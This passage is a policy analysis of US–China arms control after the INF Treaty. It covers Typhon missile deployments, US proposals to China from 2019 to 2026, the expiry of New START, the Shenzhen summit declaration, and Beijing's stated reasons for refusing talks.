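The American deployment is much smaller than the one in the 1980s. NATO planned 224 launchers for Western Europe, 108 for Pershing IIs and 116 for cruise missiles. The Army's five Typhon batteries would have 20 launchers between them, and they are meant for the whole world. If both sides went to zero, China, which has hundreds of launchers, would give up far more than it got. Moscow accepted unequal cuts in 1987, and Bohlen and colleagues argue that it could do so because its intercontinental missiles were enough to deter the United States and every smaller nuclear power. China had perhaps 100 warheads on intercontinental missiles in 2019. It has more now, but it also relies on its shorter-range missiles, most of them conventional, to keep American forces away from Taiwan.

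Typhon is also the wrong kind of missile for this purpose. Its Tomahawks descend from the nuclear cruise missiles that Moscow was partly willing to tolerate in the 1980s, but they carry conventional warheads. If Washington withdrew every Typhon from Asia, China would still face Tomahawks on American ships and submarines. Chinese military officials seem to have had this in mind in February 2019, when they said at a conference in Munich that China could discuss a treaty only after the United States had withdrawn its sea- and air-launched cruise missiles from Asia. Dark Eagle would be closer to a modern Pershing II, because it is fast and hard to intercept.

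NATO announced its missiles and its offer to negotiate them away in the same document. Washington does not appear to have said publicly which Chinese missiles it would want removed in return for withdrawing Typhon. The clearest offer came from the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr, who said in January 2025 that he would send the launchers back if China stopped harassing Philippine boats and claiming Philippine waters. China did not take up the offer.

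Washington has had more success getting allies to host its missiles than critics expected in 2018, when none had volunteered. Host-country consent is still weaker than in 1983, when five European governments had openly accepted the missiles and stood by that decision despite huge protests. Japan maintains that its Typhons are temporary. The mayor of Kadena, the Okinawan town where they were to be stored, called the plan "utterly absurd and absolutely unacceptable" and feared that it would become permanent (Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026)). As long as Japan's position is this ambiguous, Beijing can hope that local opposition will force the missiles out without any Chinese concession, much as Moscow hoped until 1983.

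Washington gave up leverage when it cancelled the battalion for Germany without asking Russia to give up any missiles in exchange. Russia had presumably wanted the battalion cancelled. Germany's decision to buy Tomahawks may restore some of the military threat, but those missiles will belong to Germany. Washington could not offer to remove them in talks with Moscow, just as it refused to negotiate over West Germany's Pershing IAs in 1987. Japan's Type-25 would raise the same difficulty in talks with Beijing.

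### Whether it is too early to tell

The United States left the treaty more than seven years ago, but the leverage depends on having missiles in place, and they have been in Asia only since April 2024. In May 1986, thirty months after the first Pershing IIs arrived in Europe, the Soviet Union had not signed a treaty either. If China took as long as the Soviet Union did, an agreement would come in 2028.

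Defenders of the withdrawal can also argue that the pressure is still growing, because more launchers are on the way and Japan is adding its own missiles. Lanoszka, who supported leaving, wrote in 2019 that the decision might prove correct, especially if it let the United States put more pressure on China and Russia. A change of leader could also matter. In 1983, few people expected a Soviet leader like Gorbachev.

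The comparison with May 1986 is less encouraging because by then talks had been going on for over a year and Gorbachev had already given way on British and French weapons. Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate about these missiles, and China has made no concession on them. In *Nuclear arms control in a post-INF Treaty period*, a Japanese analysis from just after Washington gave notice, Tosaki (2019) doubted that repeating NATO's 1979 decision would bring China to a treaty in the near term, because too many countries now had such missiles and wanted them for different reasons. He did think China might become more willing to negotiate as it grew more confident in its own forces. If he is right, China's growing strength could lead to talks even though American missiles did not.

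The United States may also be less willing to trade away Typhon than it was the Pershing II. It built the Pershing II largely to reassure its allies and could give it up without much regret, but the Army wants Typhon for its own war plans. General Ronald Clark, who commands the Army in the Pacific, said in October 2026 that exercises with long-range weapons in the region give adversaries "pause", which is an argument for keeping those weapons. To get the Pentagon to give them up, China would probably have to offer a large part of the force it has aimed at Guam and Japan.

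## What Beijing was asked to join, 2019 to 2026

The United States left the INF Treaty partly because of China's missiles, but afterwards it mostly asked China to talk about nuclear warheads. Most of those missiles are conventional, so a limit on nuclear warheads would have done little to help defend Guam or Taiwan. American officials repeated the request in several forms from 2019 to 2026, but they seldom specified what China would have to limit or what it would get in return.

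### A three-way deal without a number

Donald Trump floated the idea of three-way arms control in April 2019, four months before the INF Treaty ended, while hosting China's vice-premier, Liu He, for trade talks. He said the United States, Russia and China were all spending far too much on weapons, including nuclear ones. Later that month his officials told reporters that he wanted a deal on all nuclear weapons, not just the deployed long-range ones limited by New START. On 3 May, after a call with Vladimir Putin, Trump said the Chinese were keen to take part. Three days later the Chinese foreign ministry said China would not join any three-way negotiation on nuclear disarmament. In December the State Department invited China to a two-way dialogue on nuclear risks and arms control, but China did not take up the invitation.

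Nobody in Washington said publicly how many warheads China would be allowed. In 2019 the United States and Russia had more than 6,000 warheads each and China had 290, according to figures quoted in DW's *China to skip US-Russian nuclear talks* (2020). A freeze would have held China at less than a twentieth of either country's total. Under a common ceiling at New START's level of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could have expanded its arsenal fivefold, deployed all of it and still complied. Beijing had much more reason to consider the ceiling than the freeze, but it could not tell which, if either, Washington had in mind.

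In April 2020, ten months before New START was due to expire, Trump appointed Marshall Billingslea, a former Treasury official, as his envoy for arms control. Billingslea publicly invited China to join talks between American and Russian negotiators in Vienna on 22 June. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, declined on 9 June and said that Washington's claims to be negotiating in good faith felt "ridiculous and even surreal". Billingslea had offered China little beyond recognition as a great power, arguing that a great power ought to behave like one and negotiate. He had also made a threat in May, when he told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States knew how to spend an adversary "into oblivion".

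When the talks opened, Chinese flags stood on the table in front of empty chairs. Billingslea posted a photograph of them and called China a no-show. Fu Cong, who ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, complained that the Americans had displayed the Chinese flag without China's consent.

Hua accused the United States of dragging China in to deflect responsibility from itself. Many American supporters of New START similarly suspected that Trump had set a condition Beijing was bound to refuse so that he could let the treaty lapse. The lack of any draft fits that suspicion. But within two months Billingslea dropped his demand that China join immediately, which counts against the suspicion, though he then made other demands that Moscow disliked.

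Russia did not help Washington bring China into the talks. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that Beijing would have to agree first, and he wanted Britain and France in any wider talks. He argued that as arsenals shrink, each remaining warhead counts for more, so Russia could not ignore other countries' arsenals. France had 300 warheads and Britain 200, and on those figures the two together had far more than China. Washington had refused to count these forces in the INF talks of the 1980s and was still unwilling in 2020. As long as Britain and France stayed out, China could say that it was not the only nuclear power missing from the talks.

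By August Billingslea was asking Russia for a two-way political framework that China would be expected to join later. On 16 October Putin proposed extending New START for a year without conditions. Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, called this a non-starter unless the two countries also froze their warheads, including those New START did not cover. On 20 October the Russian foreign ministry accepted a one-year freeze as a political commitment, provided that Washington added no further demands. The State Department answered that it was ready to meet at once and finish a verifiable agreement. The talks stalled there because Moscow regarded verification as a further demand. The two governments had not settled what would count as a warhead or how to check the ones in storage.

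This exchange had the clearest terms of anything proposed in Trump's first term, since it set a duration and covered all warheads. It would also have required nothing of China, which could have kept building throughout the year.

Joe Biden dropped the demand for a freeze when he took office in January 2021. He and Putin extended New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. The extension took effect on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have expired. China therefore got five more years in which a treaty limited the two largest arsenals but not its own, without making any concession.

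### The meeting of November 2023

The Biden administration asked China for less. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, offered nuclear talks without preconditions, and on 6 November officials from the two countries met in Washington. The Americans pressed for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations analysis. The Chinese side called the meeting "consultations" on arms control and non-proliferation.

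None of this would have limited China's weapons, but China would have had to give up some secrecy, which matters more to a state with a few hundred warheads than to one with thousands. In return, China could have expected similar openness from the United States, which already published a good deal about its own forces, so the exchange did not clearly benefit China. American officials said in 2024 that they had suggested practical measures and that China had neither given a substantive reply nor agreed to a second meeting.

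China ended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*). The arms sales probably don't fully explain the decision. The United States had been selling weapons to Taiwan for decades and had approved sales in the months before November 2023, yet Chinese officials still came to Washington. No second meeting took place in the eight months before China announced it was stopping. But Taiwan matters enormously to Beijing, and withholding nuclear talks was an easy way to protest because Washington wanted them more than Beijing did.

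By then the United States had no such dialogue with Russia either. It had broken off strategic stability talks after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin had suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, which meant no more inspections, although Moscow said it would keep to the numerical limits.

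### "Denuclearization" and the end of New START

Trump returned to the subject within days of his second inauguration in January 2025, now calling it "denuclearization". Diplomats usually use that word to mean that a country gives up all its nuclear weapons, as Washington has long demanded of North Korea. Trump seemed to mean cuts by the United States, Russia and China, but he did not say how large they would be, or whether China would have to cut its arsenal, stop expanding it or only expand it more slowly. In February 2025 he also suggested that the three countries might halve their military budgets.

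In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer covered only those two countries and would not have limited China's weapons. The Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says that Trump turned the offer down, while IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026) says that he failed to respond. New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it.

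By then, American officials were citing China's absence as a reason to let New START expire. The Trump administration called the treaty obsolete because it left China out, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Thomas DiNanno, a senior arms control official at the State Department, said in February that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if the law had allowed one, citing China's "massive and deliberate buildup" (quoted in Cook, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

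In principle, the expiry gave Washington something to bargain with. China had benefited from ceilings on the two largest arsenals and evidently minded losing them, since Xi Jinping and Putin jointly criticised the expiry when they met in Beijing in May. The United States could have offered to accept a ceiling again if China accepted one too. Publicly, it offered only a new agreement, without describing its contents. Beijing refused on 27 February, about three weeks after the treaty ended.

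The administration says it was more specific in private. On 29 April Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, told a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that the United States had given Russia and China "detailed proposals" for possible first steps on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats told Davenport they could not confirm that the United States had delivered a proposal in writing. Even as Yeaw described them, the proposals do not seem to have limited how many warheads China could have.

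Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May. On the flight home he said he had raised denuclearization with Xi and had "a very positive response", though he did not want to say that anybody had committed to anything. He rejected a reporter's suggestion that he was proposing New START with China added. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement on the visit. Both governments announced a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control, "strategic stability" usually means a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first, but the Chinese were using it to describe the whole relationship, including trade and politics.

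The trip did produce one possible inducement. Trump said that he was holding back a package of arms for Taiwan worth at least $12 billion, that whether it went ahead depended on China, and that it was "a very good negotiating chip". Since China had cited such sales when it called off nuclear talks in July 2024, he could have offered to delay the package if China resumed the talks. He does not appear to have linked the two, at least in public. Such an offer would have alarmed Taiwan and much of Congress, and it would have shown Beijing that it could win concessions by suspending arms control talks.

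Trump and Xi met again in September. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* on September 24 that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's growing arsenal. The governments had also discussed an American accusation that China set off a nuclear explosion equal to 10 tons of TNT in June 2020, the month of the Vienna talks. The Hiroshima bomb was about 1,500 times as powerful. A test of any size would violate the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both countries have signed but neither has ratified.

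CNN reported on 6 October that the administration had discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear test sites with China, and that China had proposed visits to each other's weapons laboratories. Three days later, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal. Reciprocal visits would at least have given China the same kind of access that it gave. They would not have limited warheads, and neither government has published terms for them.

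American officials were also raising the testing question among the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). On 1 May Washington, London and Paris had proposed that the five discuss better ways to detect small explosions. The five met in New York in the week of 5 October for one of their occasional consultations, and none said publicly what they had discussed. On 8 October, also in New York, Yeaw repeated the charge against China in a public presentation that several diplomats called "confrontational". The presentation probably made it harder for the five to agree on a joint project on test monitoring.

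### What the three leaders signed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, in the first three-way meeting between leaders of their countries. The White House had said that Trump would discuss reducing nuclear weapons. William Alberque, a former NATO official, told Cook that the chance of a breakthrough was "near zero".

The leaders issued a short declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, the supply of petroleum products and the International Criminal Court. The fourth, which is 36 words long, concerns nuclear weapons.

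The leaders reaffirmed in its first sentence that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on those words in 1985, and the five recognised nuclear powers repeated them in January 2022. In the second sentence, the three countries pledged to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". Neither commitment would limit the three countries' own arsenals. Risk reduction means measures such as hotlines and launch notices, which a country can adopt while building as many warheads as it likes, and preventing proliferation means stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The leaders set no date for the dialogue and did not say who would conduct it or in what format.

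They also left out disarmament, even as a distant aim. In the 2022 statement, the same three countries, with Britain and France, had named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. The Arms Control Association editorial therefore describes Shenzhen as a step down, and adds that the five have already had a dialogue on nuclear risks since 2010.

This is fair, but it leaves out a small change in China's position. Beijing had turned down three-way talks in 2019, in 2020 and again that February. In Shenzhen, Xi agreed to a nuclear dialogue with both of the larger powers at the highest level, which the five-country process has never reached. Agreeing was easier because the subject was risk reduction, in which China had already acknowledged an interest in a 2025 white paper. The measure it preferred there, though, was a promise by all five powers never to use nuclear weapons first.

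The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative wrote in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026) that a commitment by the leaders, with clear directives to start expert talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives.

Xi said that the world should abolish nuclear weapons "over time" and proposed mechanisms for crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). For years China had said that it would not negotiate until the United States and Russia had made deep cuts, and the Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published remarks did not repeat this condition. He may have left it out to signal that China was open to talks, or he may simply have thought it rude to make demands of his guests at a short meeting about peace. Ryabkov said the next day that,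 as he understood it, China's position had not changed.

If Trump's account is right, Chinese officials were still asking for American cuts. He told Fox News on the morning of the summit that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese answered by asking whether he would reduce his own by 2,000. He did not say who had asked or when. Neither the declaration nor Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions the figure, so the claim is best read as Trump's version of a private conversation.

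The figure of 2,000 is the only number for a US–China trade that either president seems to have mentioned in public. It can hardly refer to deployed warheads, since New START had allowed the United States only 1,550 of those. The United States had about 3,700 warheads in its stockpile and well over a thousand retired ones waiting to be dismantled, more than 5,000 in all. A cut of 2,000 from the stockpile would leave about 1,700, nearly three times China's 600 or so. If retired warheads counted, Washington could make more than half of the cut by dismantling those.

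On these terms China would accept a freeze and the United States would make a cut, so the gap between them would narrow but not close. China had previously asked for a much larger cut. In July 2020 Fu Cong said that China would gladly join talks if the United States came down to its level, which then meant giving up more than 5,000 warheads. But Chinese officials may have picked 2,000 because they expected Trump to refuse. Trump told Fox News that a country needed only about ten nuclear weapons, but that a deep cut was "a hard thing" for him to do.

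The declaration led to little follow-up. Putin said at a press conference that it set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Wang Yi said the three countries would stay in touch at working level. Ryabkov thought the declaration might become a starting point, but he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with Washington alone or among all three (Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). He also insisted that nuclear risks could not be discussed separately from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. If Moscow holds to that, even the dialogue promised in Shenzhen could stall over its agenda.

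On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said that the three foreign ministries would keep working on what the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, but that no three-way consultations were planned (Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026)). The December issue of the Arms Control Association's magazine reported that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China in any format.

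### Whether China ever had a text to answer

As far as is publicly known, nobody has given China a draft that contained a limit. The closest were the "detailed proposals" that Yeaw mentioned in April 2026, and it is unclear whether these were written down. The American suggestions after the 2023 meeting were about risk reduction. New START already had numerical limits and inspections, but Trump ruled out adding China to it. In 2019, 2020 and February 2026, Beijing refused to start negotiating, so those refusals are poor evidence of which limits it would accept.

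Washington could have published an offer to China even while Beijing refused to talk, as NATO did in 1979 when Moscow was refusing too. American officials could fairly answer that there is no point in drafting a treaty for a government that will not negotiate. But Washington may also have held back because any ceiling it proposed would have been awkward at home. A ceiling well above China's arsenal would have meant approving a Chinese buildup to that level, and one near China's level would have required enormous American cuts.

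ECFR describes one ceiling that might avoid most of this, New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, thinks China would be unlikely to exceed that number even with a missile in every launcher it has. The three countries could promise to stay under 700 without giving up much, and China would formally have the same limit as the other two. But a voluntary promise without inspections might not last. In its editorial, the Arms Control Association prefers that the five recognised nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. This would be simpler but would leave China with about 600 warheads while the United States and Russia kept several thousand each.

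A clear text might not have been enough, though, because China has also resisted new agreements to give warning of missile launches, a modest measure whose terms are well understood. Russia has agreements with both the United States and China under which each side warns the other before certain launches. A three-way version would need little new drafting and would limit no weapons. China warned the United States and other countries before two missile tests over the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, but it has rebuffed calls to commit to such warnings in any new agreement.

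## Beijing's reasons for refusing, and the replies

Fu Cong gave China's best-known answer to the American invitation on 8 July 2020. CNN's *China says it won't join nuclear talks* quotes him as saying that China would be "happy to participate the next day" if the United States came down to China's level, though he added that he knew this was not going to happen. In October he told a Russian newspaper that it might not happen in his lifetime. The transcript of that interview, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020), is the fullest public version of Beijing's case and includes several objections that have little to do with the size of the arsenals.

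### The difference in size

In 2020 China had about 320 warheads, according to an estimate quoted by CNN. The United States had about 5,800, counting retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. That is a ratio of 18 to one, or about 12 to one without the retired warheads. Three kinds of agreement would have treated this ratio very differently:

| Design | US warheads | Chinese warheads | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
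| Freeze | 5,800 | 320 | Ratio stays at 18 to one; nobody cuts |
| Both cut by 50% | 2,900 | 160 | Ratio stays at 18 to one; the US scraps 2,900 and China 160 |
| Common ceiling of 5,800 | 5,800 | up to 5,800 | China may add 5,480; nobody cuts |
| Common ceiling of 1,550 | 1,550 | up to 1,550 | The US scraps 4,250; China may add 1,230 |
| Common ceiling of 320 | 320 | 320 | The US scraps 5,480; China may not grow |

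The ceilings in the table cover all warheads, whereas New START's limit of 1,550 covered only deployed ones.

Beijing might well like an equal percentage cut even less than a freeze, even though the United States would scrap 18 warheads for each Chinese one. A small nuclear power has to consider how many of its warheads would survive an attack. War on the Rocks' *Restrain and Hedge* assumes that the United States would aim two warheads at each Chinese silo, since some would fail. If every Chinese warhead were a separate target, attacking all 320 under the freeze would take 640 warheads, or 11% of the American arsenal. After both sides had cut by half, it would take 320, still 11%, but if the same share of China's warheads survived, China would have half as many left to retaliate with. If China had built up to a common ceiling of 1,550, the attack would take 3,100 warheads, twice as many as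 the United States would be allowed. In practice there are fewer targets than warheads, because one missile can carry several and China keeps most of its warheads in storage.

Fu was in effect asking for the common ceiling in the last row of the table, the version that demanded the most of Washington. American Security Project (2020) puts the required American cut at 95%, and China would not have had to cut anything.

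In *Toward Trilateral Arms Control*, Kroenig and Massa (2021) looked for designs that the United States, Russia and China might all accept. Although they wanted China in arms control, they concede that a freeze would have the same practical effect as a treaty with unequal limits. A freeze might offend Beijing less because the text would impose the same rule on everyone, and China is very sensitive about "unequal treaties", its name for the agreements foreign powers forced on it before 1949. A common ceiling of 1,550 warheads avoids that problem, but it means approving a Chinese buildup.

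Kroenig and Massa also describe two compromises. Under one, the United States and Russia would add a second, lower ceiling to their own treaty that would take effect only if China accepted a verifiable freeze. Under the other, the countries would stop making fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at the core of a warhead. They estimated that China had enough plutonium for about 400 warheads, and at most 800, so its arsenal could have grown somewhat without catching up. Beijing had previously been unwilling to sign such a cutoff.

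American officials answered the size argument by pointing to the growth of China's arsenal. In June 2020, Billingslea accused Beijing of a rapid buildup aimed at parity. Fu denied this in November, saying in *Statement by Director-General FU Cong at the EU Non-proliferation and Disarmament Conference* (Fu, 2020) that China's policy of minimum deterrence, meaning a force just large enough to retaliate, ruled out any large expansion "by definition". But the Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s in 2020 to the low 600s of warheads in 2024, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. China's stockpile is still only about a sixth the size of the American one, so its objection about size has some force, though less than it had in 2020.

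China also benefited from the limits it would not join. A Carnegie Endowment analysis published in April 2019 estimated that if New START lapsed, the United States could add 400 warheads to its land-based intercontinental missiles and 216 to its submarines by the late 2020s. Those 616 warheads would have been nearly twice China's whole arsenal at the time. Beijing therefore had its own reasons to help keep the treaty alive. It urged the United States and Russia to extend it, but offered nothing towards an extension itself.

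The difference in arsenal size also doesn't explain why China refused even to talk. In July 2019 a nuclear expert in Beijing told the Carnegie Endowment he thought China should join discussions with the United States and Russia, because it could then ask whether they were willing to reduce their arsenals. A smaller power can enter negotiations, argue for a common ceiling, and still refuse if the others insist on a freeze.

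### Jeffrey Lewis's limit of 700

Most of these problems come from counting warheads. Lewis's alternative is New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which avoids them because China could accept it without cutting anything. War on the Rocks counts 350 new Chinese silos. Even with a missile in every one, China would have room for another 350 missiles and bombers.

Under a shared limit, China could finish what it was building, and the United States could do much of the checking by satellite, because silos are large and do not move. A shared limit also answers the "unequal treaty" objection better than a freeze does, and it makes it hard to argue that the difference in arsenal size rules out every agreement.

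The proposal is less attractive to Washington. It does not limit how many warheads each missile carries, and it leaves out the missiles that can hit American bases in Asia. About 60% of China's nuclear-capable missiles have INF range, according to the American Security Project, and New START did not cover missiles of that range. If China has no plans to exceed 700, the promise would constrain it very little. But it would give Washington a first Chinese commitment to build on.

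It also works only while the ceiling stays high. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Pompeo Opens the Door to Deep US Nuclear Cuts* considers cutting the limit in half, to 350. China had so few long-range missiles then that it would still have had plenty of room, but now its new silos alone could use up the limit. The deep American and Russian cuts that Beijing has long demanded could thus lower the ceiling so far that China would have to cut its own forces too.

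### What inspectors would learn

Fu said China was the most open of the nuclear powers about its doctrine, which is never to use nuclear weapons first. But he said it had to keep "a certain degree of ambiguity" about how many weapons it had, because its force was small and faced a much larger one. He would not confirm any estimate of China's arsenal, or even say whether it was larger than those of Britain and France.

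Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, give a general argument for this kind of caution. They ask why states so seldom limit their weapons when an agreement would save everyone money, and they doubt that the fear of cheating explains it. A state can show that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in, but the inspectors may also learn things that would help the other side in a war.

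In their model, one state can build weapons secretly while another watches it. Leaving aside the discount on future gains, the first state will obey an agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches it if it has not succeeded yet. S is what the agreement saves the two sides by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheat gains from the new weapons, compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying to build them. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, either because monitoring catches the programme or because the programme succeeds and everyone can see the finished weapons.

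With the invented values λ = 10%, S = 10, G = 60 and k = 1, monitoring must have at least a 44% chance of catching the programme in each period. If G rises to 90, the minimum rises to 78%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Inspections are unnecessary where satellites and spies can meet it.

Otherwise the watched state has to open up. As it does, the watching state learns more about its weapons and defences, until the watching state would do better by attacking or building up than by keeping the agreement. This limits how open the watched state can safely be, and Coe and Vaynman call that limit the security requirement. If the limit is below the minimum openness needed to verify compliance, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. But if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be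 possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

They test this on Iraq, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War superpowers. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might disclose that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". Britain did not want France to discover how little its promise of protection was worth, though it was not hiding forbidden weapons. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and some of the disputed sites were Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him.

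They expect the problem to be worst in closed states, where the government controls the press and the military runs the sites to be inspected. China resembles such a state, though it is not one of their cases. Its small arsenal adds to the problem, because the arsenal's survival depends partly on an attacker not knowing where all of it is.

The level of a limit also affects how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a state to 100 nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than banning them, because cheating would make less difference. By the same reasoning, a freeze at 320 would need closer monitoring than a ceiling of 1,550. A hundred hidden warheads would add nearly a third to China's arsenal under the freeze, but only about 6% if China had built up to the ceiling. So the freeze, which Beijing has most reason to reject because its arsenal is smaller, would probably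 also require the most intrusive inspections.

Washington can answer that negotiators solved this problem in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept the same inspections of its own sites. In the second round of INF talks, it settled for continuous access to one factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership also decided its military's objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic waste than with protecting the country. Both governments saw the risk as severe in 1983 and mild in 1987, partly because the inspections had changed and partly because different people were judging them.

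China could also publish a total without saying where anything was. Fu would presumably answer that even a total helps an attacker by revealing how many warheads it has to find. Without a total, an attacker that had destroyed 50 warheads would not know whether 10 or 150 were left. This is a reasonable concern for a very small force, but it matters less as the force grows.

Secrecy also hurts China. The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2021 that Beijing was enlarging its long-range forces without saying where it would stop, and American planners who don't know the limit will tend to assume a high one. Fu's interviewer told him that Billingslea had spoken of a Chinese arsenal of 1,000 warheads, when the Pentagon's own estimate was in the low 200s. Fu mocked the discrepancy, but Billingslea could make such a claim only because Beijing published no figure.

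Worry about inspections may not explain China's refusal, because China declined before anyone had proposed a specific inspection. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before anyone can consider how to enforce it.

### Missiles on land

China's objection to an agreement like the INF Treaty is simpler. PISM and Admiral Harris both estimated that up to 95% of China's missiles were of the type the treaty banned. A ban that again exempted air- and sea-launched missiles would have eliminated most of China's missiles while letting the United States keep its main conventional weapons in Asia.

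Fu also told a conference in Moscow in November 2019 that China kept its missiles on its own territory, while the United States wanted to put some "on our threshold", where they would threaten China's nuclear forces, according to Interfax's *Beijing to view U.S. missile placement near Chinese borders as security threat*. A year earlier, Zhao had reported the same fear among Chinese strategists, who believed that even missiles with conventional warheads could destroy part of China's small nuclear arsenal.

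This is a good argument about American missiles in Japan, but a missile on Chinese soil can still hit an air base in Japan or a port in Taiwan. Zhao thought both governments were acting defensively, China to keep American forces away from its coast and the United States to protect its bases and allies nearby.

The more serious problem with the objection is that Washington was by then asking mostly for limits on nuclear warheads, which China could have accepted while keeping every conventional missile. But China's nuclear and conventional missiles are hard to separate. The Carnegie Endowment wrote that China had many hundreds of land-based missiles of INF range, and that fewer than 100 of them could carry nuclear warheads. Some, such as the DF-26, can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Inspectors looking for nuclear warheads might therefore have to visit bases whose conventional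 missiles China would rely on in a war over Taiwan. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the weapon being limited would be located close to other military secrets.

New START's counting rules would also have suited China poorly. The expert in Beijing told the Carnegie Endowment that China did not keep nuclear warheads on its land-based missiles in peacetime. The treaty limited deployed warheads but not stored ones, so it would have counted hardly any of China's. Any agreement that limited China in practice would have needed new rules for storage sites, which are harder to inspect than silos.

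### No first use, missile defence and allies

Fu argued that the two arsenals would not be equally dangerous even if they were the same size, because China promises never to use nuclear weapons first and the United States does not. He complained that the United States had even discussed using them in response to cyberattacks. In his view, China could use its weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, while the United States might start a nuclear war.

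American officials have good reason not to rely on China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Nobody can verify it, and a Chinese leader could abandon it in a crisis without moving any missiles. Washington avoids making the same promise because its allies count on American nuclear weapons to deter a large conventional attack. Beijing can reply that the United States could make the pledge too and see what followed, but those allies would bear the risk.

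Missile defence matters most to a country with few warheads. If ten Chinese missiles survived an American attack, a modest number of interceptors might stop most of them, but 500 surviving missiles would overwhelm any existing defence. Fu called nuclear weapons and missile defence "two sides of the same coin" and said that China would insist on discussing both. Kroenig and Massa cite Zhao's proposal to combine the two by allowing China one additional missile for every four American interceptors, so forty interceptors would entitle it to ten more missiles.

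Defenders of American policy say Washington has offered restraint and been turned down. Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t*, writes that Russia and China rejected American offers on missile defence and other weapons that they had said they wanted limited. At least two of the sources he cites for this concern Russia alone, so his claim is less well supported for China. A better reply is that Fu himself listed missile defence, no first use and strategic stability as subjects for talks between Beijing and Washington. Those were reasons to meet, yet China stopped after a single meeting in November 2023.

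Fu thought it was fairer to group China with Britain and France than with the nuclear superpowers, except that Britain and France had strong allies and China did not. The comparison was reasonable in 2020 but is less so now that China has more warheads than those two countries combined.

Alliances also affect what Beijing fears from a ceiling below the American level. The Hill suggests that China may refuse a cap of 1,000 to 1,500 warheads because the United States could use its nuclear superiority to pressure it in a crisis over Taiwan. This fear is plausible, since Kroenig and Massa write that Washington would like to keep a clear edge over China, in both numbers and quality, to deter it and reassure allies. They also suggest that the United States acknowledge that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. China has long wanted this acknowledgment, but Washington has been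 unwilling to give it.

### The charge that the invitation was a pretext

In the Kommersant interview, Fu called the invitation "a trick" that would let the United States walk away from New START. He had made a similar accusation about the INF Treaty in August 2019, saying, according to TASS's *China*, that Washington was blaming Russia to get a free hand in developing weapons. His best example was the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which, he pointed out, Washington had left even though the American government itself had said all sides were complying.

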